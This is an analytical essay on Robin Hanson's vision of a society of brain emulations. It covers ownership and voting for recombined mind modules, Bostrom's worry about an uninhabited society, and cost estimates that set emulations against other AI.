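Hanson says in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* that supply and demand set prices but do not determine who owns things or whether ems are slaves. He expects ems to be free partly because the first will be volunteers, but that doesn't protect modules. Someone who rents out a copy of a musician's auditory cortex is not obviously enslaving anybody, and the module can't complain or testify. The musician's clan could forbid this by contract, but a thief who took only that module might be charged with software piracy instead of kidnapping.

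Bostrom suggests that before an upload modifies her own mind, she make a copy of herself and give the copy the authority to reverse the change within a set time. This could protect someone who was replacing parts of her mind, as long as she still owned them. If she had rented her executive module, its owner might refuse to let her copy remove it.

Voting is already a problem with whole copies, since anyone rich enough could make enough copies of himself to form a majority. Hanson thinks one vote per em works badly. He considers it feasible to weight votes by running speed, though this would require intrusive monitoring. The essay *3. Uploading*, on the Alignment Forum, proposes counting the original biological person once, with all the copies sharing one vote and one set of rights. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* similarly suggested treating each family of copies as one citizen and letting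 members who change enough apply to leave. Another replied that being a copy is a matter of degree, so the law would need some boundary between a copy and a child.

With recombined minds, it isn't clear which original to count. If the vote goes with the executive module, and most workers use Bob's, then most of the workforce shares Bob's one vote. Lawmakers could instead split each original's vote into fifths, one for each module. But if every worker is made of the same five modules from five different people, the whole workforce still has only one vote out of 1,000, and the other 999 belong to people or parts of people that nobody employs. If lawmakers give every assembled mind a vote, an owner can win elections by assembling more of them.

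Counting whose welfare matters is harder still, because no law can settle it. Suppose 400,000 accountants share 1,000 executive modules, each attending to one accountant after another. If experience depends on the executive module, there might be 1,000 people. If it depends on each accountant's own memories and feelings, there might be 400,000. If it requires all the parts of a brain to interact constantly, there might be none. Hanson's favourable view of em society relies partly on the huge number of ems who would be glad to exist, and this number could be impossible to estimate.

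### A rich society with nobody in it

Bostrom worries most that recombining minds could leave nobody whose welfare matters. He points out that most people value companies and states only for what they do for human beings, and see nothing wrong in deleting software. A surgeon also wrongs nobody by removing a diseased module from a brain if the rest then works better. A civilisation could consist entirely of things like these, some larger than a human mind and some smaller. It might be rich and technically brilliant but have nobody to benefit. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society", and in *Superintelligence* he compares it to a Disneyland with no children. He does not object to minds running on computers, as long as they are conscious and their welfare matters.

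He doesn't explain why outsourcing would eliminate consciousness. He argues that evolution produced conscious minds because they were useful in the past, and that nothing guarantees they will stay useful once other designs are possible. This supports the possibility but gives little evidence of how likely it is, and he claims only that it is possible. Modules that exchange signals as richly as brain regions do might well form conscious minds. Consciousness seems more likely to be lost if they exchange only short, standardised messages, which would also make them easiest to trade. The opposite risk is that some modules can suffer and no law protects them.

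Even if the workers are conscious, Bostrom fears that the most competitive life might be endless drudgery, spent "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He doubts that art, humour and play would survive as ways of showing off, because much display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce by copying. Uploads could also hire auditors to inspect their minds directly, which might take fewer resources than showing off through poetry.

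In defending human habits against Alexander, Hanson also argues that it makes more sense to repair and reuse brain modules than to throw them out, though he offers no long-term assurances. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that competition will strip away human abilities, but a much weaker answer to Bostrom, because in the outsourcing scenario all the useful modules could survive while the people they came from disappeared.

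Bostrom considers banning outsourcing but prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that lead worthwhile lives. He doubts that people would spend their own money to preserve such minds. Even if everyone wanted them to exist far in the future, each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so most would leave it to others. He also thinks only a single worldwide authority could maintain the policy, since any country that adopted it alone would fall behind the rest. He acknowledges that this authority could become a permanent tyranny.

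Coase observed that a sales tax makes firms larger because it applies to exchanges on a market but not to the same exchanges inside a firm. A tax on renting modules would similarly encourage employers to buy modules and assemble them permanently, which would reduce the trade in parts without saving any whole people. To do what Bostrom wants, the tax would have to depend on how a mind is built, and officials would need a way to tell which designs are conscious.

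### Whether to disown them

In the blog post *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson compares people who reject em society to parents who disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. He thinks such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their deepest values or just an opinion they picked up. Foragers criticised farmers, and farmers criticised industrial society, so people today should expect to dislike some of what comes next. He advises them to study their descendants' lives in detail, learn what those descendants enjoy and are proud of, and listen to their criticisms of the present. If someone does this and still wants to disown them, Hanson can't confidently say that she is wrong.

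Taking the residents' point of view is good advice for whole ems, and probably for trimmed ones, who could explain what they like about their lives. It is harder to follow with recombined minds. A rented language module could produce an eloquent defence of its society even if no one there felt anything, so people would first have to find out whether anyone did.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson extends the argument to human-level AIs. He says they will be our descendants rather than rival aliens, and fighting them because they are strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake". Bostrom had already rejected evolutionary success as a measure of worth. If a plague killed every mammal on Earth, he writes, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make its victory good.

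## Would there be enough emulations, and enough work for them, to form a society?

The em lawyers in the wage example cost $5 an hour to run, and no other machine could do their work. A society of emulated workers needs both conditions to roughly hold. If running a copy costs more than a person's wage, employers will hire people, and if another kind of AI does the job better for less, they will use that.

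### What one emulation would cost to run

The 2026 memo on LessWrong starts from a model by Zanichelli and colleagues in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses can briefly strengthen or weaken. The memo counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

1. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If the software updates all of them every tenth of a millisecond, the chips spend most of their time moving data, and one emulation needs 400,000 to a million chips.
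2. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all those updates are wasted. The software can instead update a synapse when a spike reaches it, and work out then what happened in between. The arithmetic now needs only about 5,000 chips.
3. The chips must still hold the state of every synapse, busy or idle. With the extra numbers needed for learning, and with some of the weakest synapses removed, the central estimate is 2 petabytes. That would fill 25,000 chips, which the author rounds to 20,000, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000.
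4. At $2 an hour to rent each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour.

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so at human speed the emulation costs 200 times as much. The same chips could run it up to about five times faster, which would cut the cost to $8,000 per hour of work, still 40 times the wage.

According to the memo's forecast, the world's AI chips will equal about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If used for nothing else, they could run about 2,000 emulations, enough people for a large village. One per cent of the chips could run about 20.

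The speed limit also matters for the society models, because Hanson expects a typical em to run a thousand times faster than a human. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds to finish each step, and calculating what the neurons do takes 11 microseconds. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond, about the time a signal takes to cross the network between chips. Thousandfold speeds would therefore need a different kind of machine. Hanson's growth forecast could still hold without them, since he says faster minds should add little to growth.

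### Which assumptions matter most

| Change to the central estimate | Chips for one emulation |
|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | 400,000 to 1 million |
| Give each neuron 500 compartments instead of five | About 230,000 |
| Keep all the weak synapses | About 40,000 |
| Remove many more of the weak synapses | About 10,000 |

The second row assumes that the arithmetic for each neuron grows in proportion to its compartments. Up to a point, adding detail inside the neuron requires few extra chips, because the synapses fill the memory anyway. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, using the simplest possible neurons. With enough added detail, arithmetic becomes the limit and the number of chips rises quickly. If Jones is right that a model must track molecules, none of these figures is useful.

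Nobody has tested how many synapses a detailed brain model can lose and still work. Missing synapses might cause amnesia, so the emulation that needs the least computing power could also be the least like the original person.

Copies of one person could share some computer memory. In the memo's compact format, a synapse takes 10 bytes before learning is added, and about 4 of them record where it leads. Copies that last an hour would hardly rewire themselves, so they could all use one wiring table, which would save at most 40%.

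Specialised hardware could help more. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years over the past few decades, processing power has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Neuromorphic chips move less data because they work only when a spike arrives. The largest such system they describe, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take over 1,300.

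### Prices by the time anyone can build one

The $40,000 is a 2026 price for something nobody can build in 2026. Suppose the cost of running a given emulation falls 1.6-fold every two years, in line with the slow improvement in memory speed:

| Year | Why this year | Cost per hour at human speed | Cost per hour of work at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Today's prices | $40,000 | $8,000 |
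| 2048 | Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation | $230 | $45 |
| 2064 | Sandberg's median date for the technology | $5 | $1 |

(The last date comes from *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do most things people can.)

On these assumptions, an emulation would cost about as much as a senior professional in 2048, and by 2064 its cost would fall to the $5 in the wage example. So the memo's figures are a poor argument against cheap emulations if the technology takes decades, but a much better one if AI speeds up neuroscience enough for emulations to arrive within a few years, before chips become much cheaper.

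### What a scan would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of today's fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one would take about 190,000 years of microscope time. The memo puts the cost at around $100 billion. Schons scales up from the mouse and gets about the same cost for the first complete human wiring map, and tens of billions for each later one. His optimistic budget for the first human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, so he is assuming that prices will fall, and he says the budget could easily be ten times too low.

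Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper, though the best current method is even slower than an electron microscope, taking six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Faster light microscopes exist, but they don't yet resolve enough detail. If one did, a scan might take 16,000 years of microscope time and cost about $4 billion.

Even $100 billion would be small beside the roughly $700 billion a year it would cost to run 2,000 copies at 2026 prices. The price of a scan has more effect on how many different people could be emulated. Hanson forecasts that competition will push wages close to the cost of hardware, but he assumes about 1,000 scanned humans, and at $4 billion each their scans would cost $4 trillion. An early em workforce would more likely come from a handful of people, and whoever owned the best scan could charge a high price for it.

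### Is other AI less than halfway there?

Even if emulations were cheap, there would have to be work for them to do. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which would allow a substantial period of high demand for em labour. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he describes the book as an analysis of the world if ems are the first kind of cheap human-level AI. According to Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he defines the em era as beginning once ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs, so by that definition it would never begin if other AI had already displaced them.

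By late 2026, AI can do a great deal of expert work. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of 35 when he ran it. He treats what such a staff should do in future as a separate question. In mathematics, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes a wave of AI proofs of open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

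There is no agreed way to measure the halfway point. Hanson has often measured progress by income, and mental work still brings in far more income when people do it than when machines do, so by that measure AI may not be halfway in 2026. But his assumption is about the year emulations arrive. For it to hold, even on Schons's optimistic date, AI would have to make little further economic progress for more than twenty years.

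Hanson has given several reasons to expect ems first. He argued that other AI was progressing so slowly that it would need centuries. Brains are highly integrated, he wrote, while programmers build software from separate modules that they can write quickly but soon go out of date. Once brains could run on the same fast hardware, ems would win back many of the jobs that people had lost to computers. He thought the book would still be useful if ems earned only a tenth of world income. After it came out, he raised his estimate of the chance that it would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%.

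The argument about modules works better against the software of 2016 than against language models, which learn their abilities within one large network instead of being assembled from hand-written parts. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, in 2024 Hanson still expected ems to come before other cheap AGI, though most researchers expect the reverse. In a podcast interview whose topics are listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, he compared ems with language models and discussed reaching full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years.

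Belkin observes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that a sensible person a quarter-century ago would have bet against both machine learning and brain measurement as routes to digital intelligence. Since then, only machine learning has produced it.

### Could emulations catch up?

Advanced AI could bring emulations forward. The memo's author estimates how long the work would take if machines could do all the thinking:

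1. Learning how neurons and synapses change over time would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
2. Scanning and testing at least one mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months, with thousands of microscopes working at once.

Most of this has to happen in order, so it would take 7 to 20 months, or longer if a test fails. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up every step, since many depend on chemistry and on skills that take people years to learn. So emulations might follow advanced AI by only a year or two, but by then AI would already be doing the work emulations could have done.

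Emulations would also be far more expensive to run than AI models. A leading AI model needs about 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of the model. Cheaper chips wouldn't change this ratio, because they would make both cheaper. An employer would choose the emulation only if it were worth more than a thousand AI workers, or if the job had to go to a human mind. Future AI models may need more chips, but even if each needed 100, the chips for one emulation could run 200 of them.

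A lasting ban on more capable AI would change this, because there would be time to develop emulations and they would face less competition. The memo puts the chance of both such a ban and emulations proving useful during it at about 1%.

### Who would still pay for emulations?

Some customers care who does the work. A patient may want her own therapist, and fans may want one particular singer. The living person can usually do the work for an ordinary wage, so an emulation helps only if that person has died or thousands of people want her at once. The emulation would also have to talk to customers at human speed, so its owner would pay the full $230 an hour in 2048. The first emulations will probably be generic, and generic emulations couldn't do this kind of work.

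A second group would be people who want to be emulated themselves, probably so that they can survive their own deaths. Running one person continuously at human speed would cost about $350 million a year at 2026 prices, $2 million in 2048 and $46,000 in 2064. Hanson points out that slow retirement is very cheap, since an em's cost falls in proportion to its speed. But even a paused em has to be stored, and at the memo's cloud storage price of $20 a month per terabyte, 2 petabytes would cost $40,000 a month.

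Researchers would want emulations too, but much of their demand would be for mouse emulations. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons would need about 20 chips, which would cost $40 an hour. Few experiments need a human copy to run for years.

Another proposal is to copy trusted people so that the copies can supervise AI systems. The memo objects that living people with AI tools could do this far more cheaply, and that a slightly inaccurate copy might behave as if it were drunk or insane.

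Together these uses might support thousands of emulations, and eventually many more if prices keep falling. Their society would resemble a retirement community with a research laboratory more than it would Hanson's cities. Most residents would live on savings, gifts or research grants, so wages would matter less to them than whether anyone could copy them, switch them off or stop paying for their storage.

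### What carries over to other machines

The wage argument still works, but it can now imply that there would be no ems. If AI does an hour of legal work for $1 and the hardware for an em lawyer to do the same work costs $5, nobody will run even one em lawyer.

Hanson's conclusions that depend only on cheap copying would hold for any software worker. Some of these conclusions already hold for language models, since a company trains a model once and then runs a vast number of copies, many of which last for a single conversation.

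Hanson's predictions about marriage, religion, retirement and loyalty within clans don't carry over to AI workers, because he derives them from the workers being human. Shulman's argument about superorganisms carries over in part. It requires copies to share aims and accept deletion. Copies of an AI could do both, but whether they did would depend on how their makers trained them.

### Would there be a time when minds can only be copied whole?

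Hanson's society exists in the period between the first emulations and the time when engineers can redesign them. If emulations come after advanced AI, that period could be very short, because the AI that helped build the first emulation could immediately start experimenting on copies of it.

They would also have a strong financial reason to do so. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match what a brain does, and about eight H100s could supply that. Nobody knows how to build a model that efficient from a brain, but an owner paying for 20,000 chips would gain a lot from learning which parts of the emulation she could replace with something simpler. The memo suggests training small networks to imitate each region, spike by spike. If that worked, the networks would be modules that engineers had made as a side effect of saving money.

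The author thinks this could reproduce a few seconds of a person's behaviour at moderate cost, but is much less confident about how her beliefs and memories would develop over years. The training data for that might have to come from running her as an emulation for years, which may wrong her. Knowing how the cortex learns also wouldn't reveal what her synapses have stored, because her brain encodes memories in its own way. AI might therefore give engineers good general-purpose parts long before it let them move her memories into another mind.

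Anyone who only wanted a worker would probably use those replacement parts, or no brain emulation at all. Someone who had paid to survive her own death would have good reason to refuse the replacements, even if keeping the original parts meant she could only afford to run more slowly.
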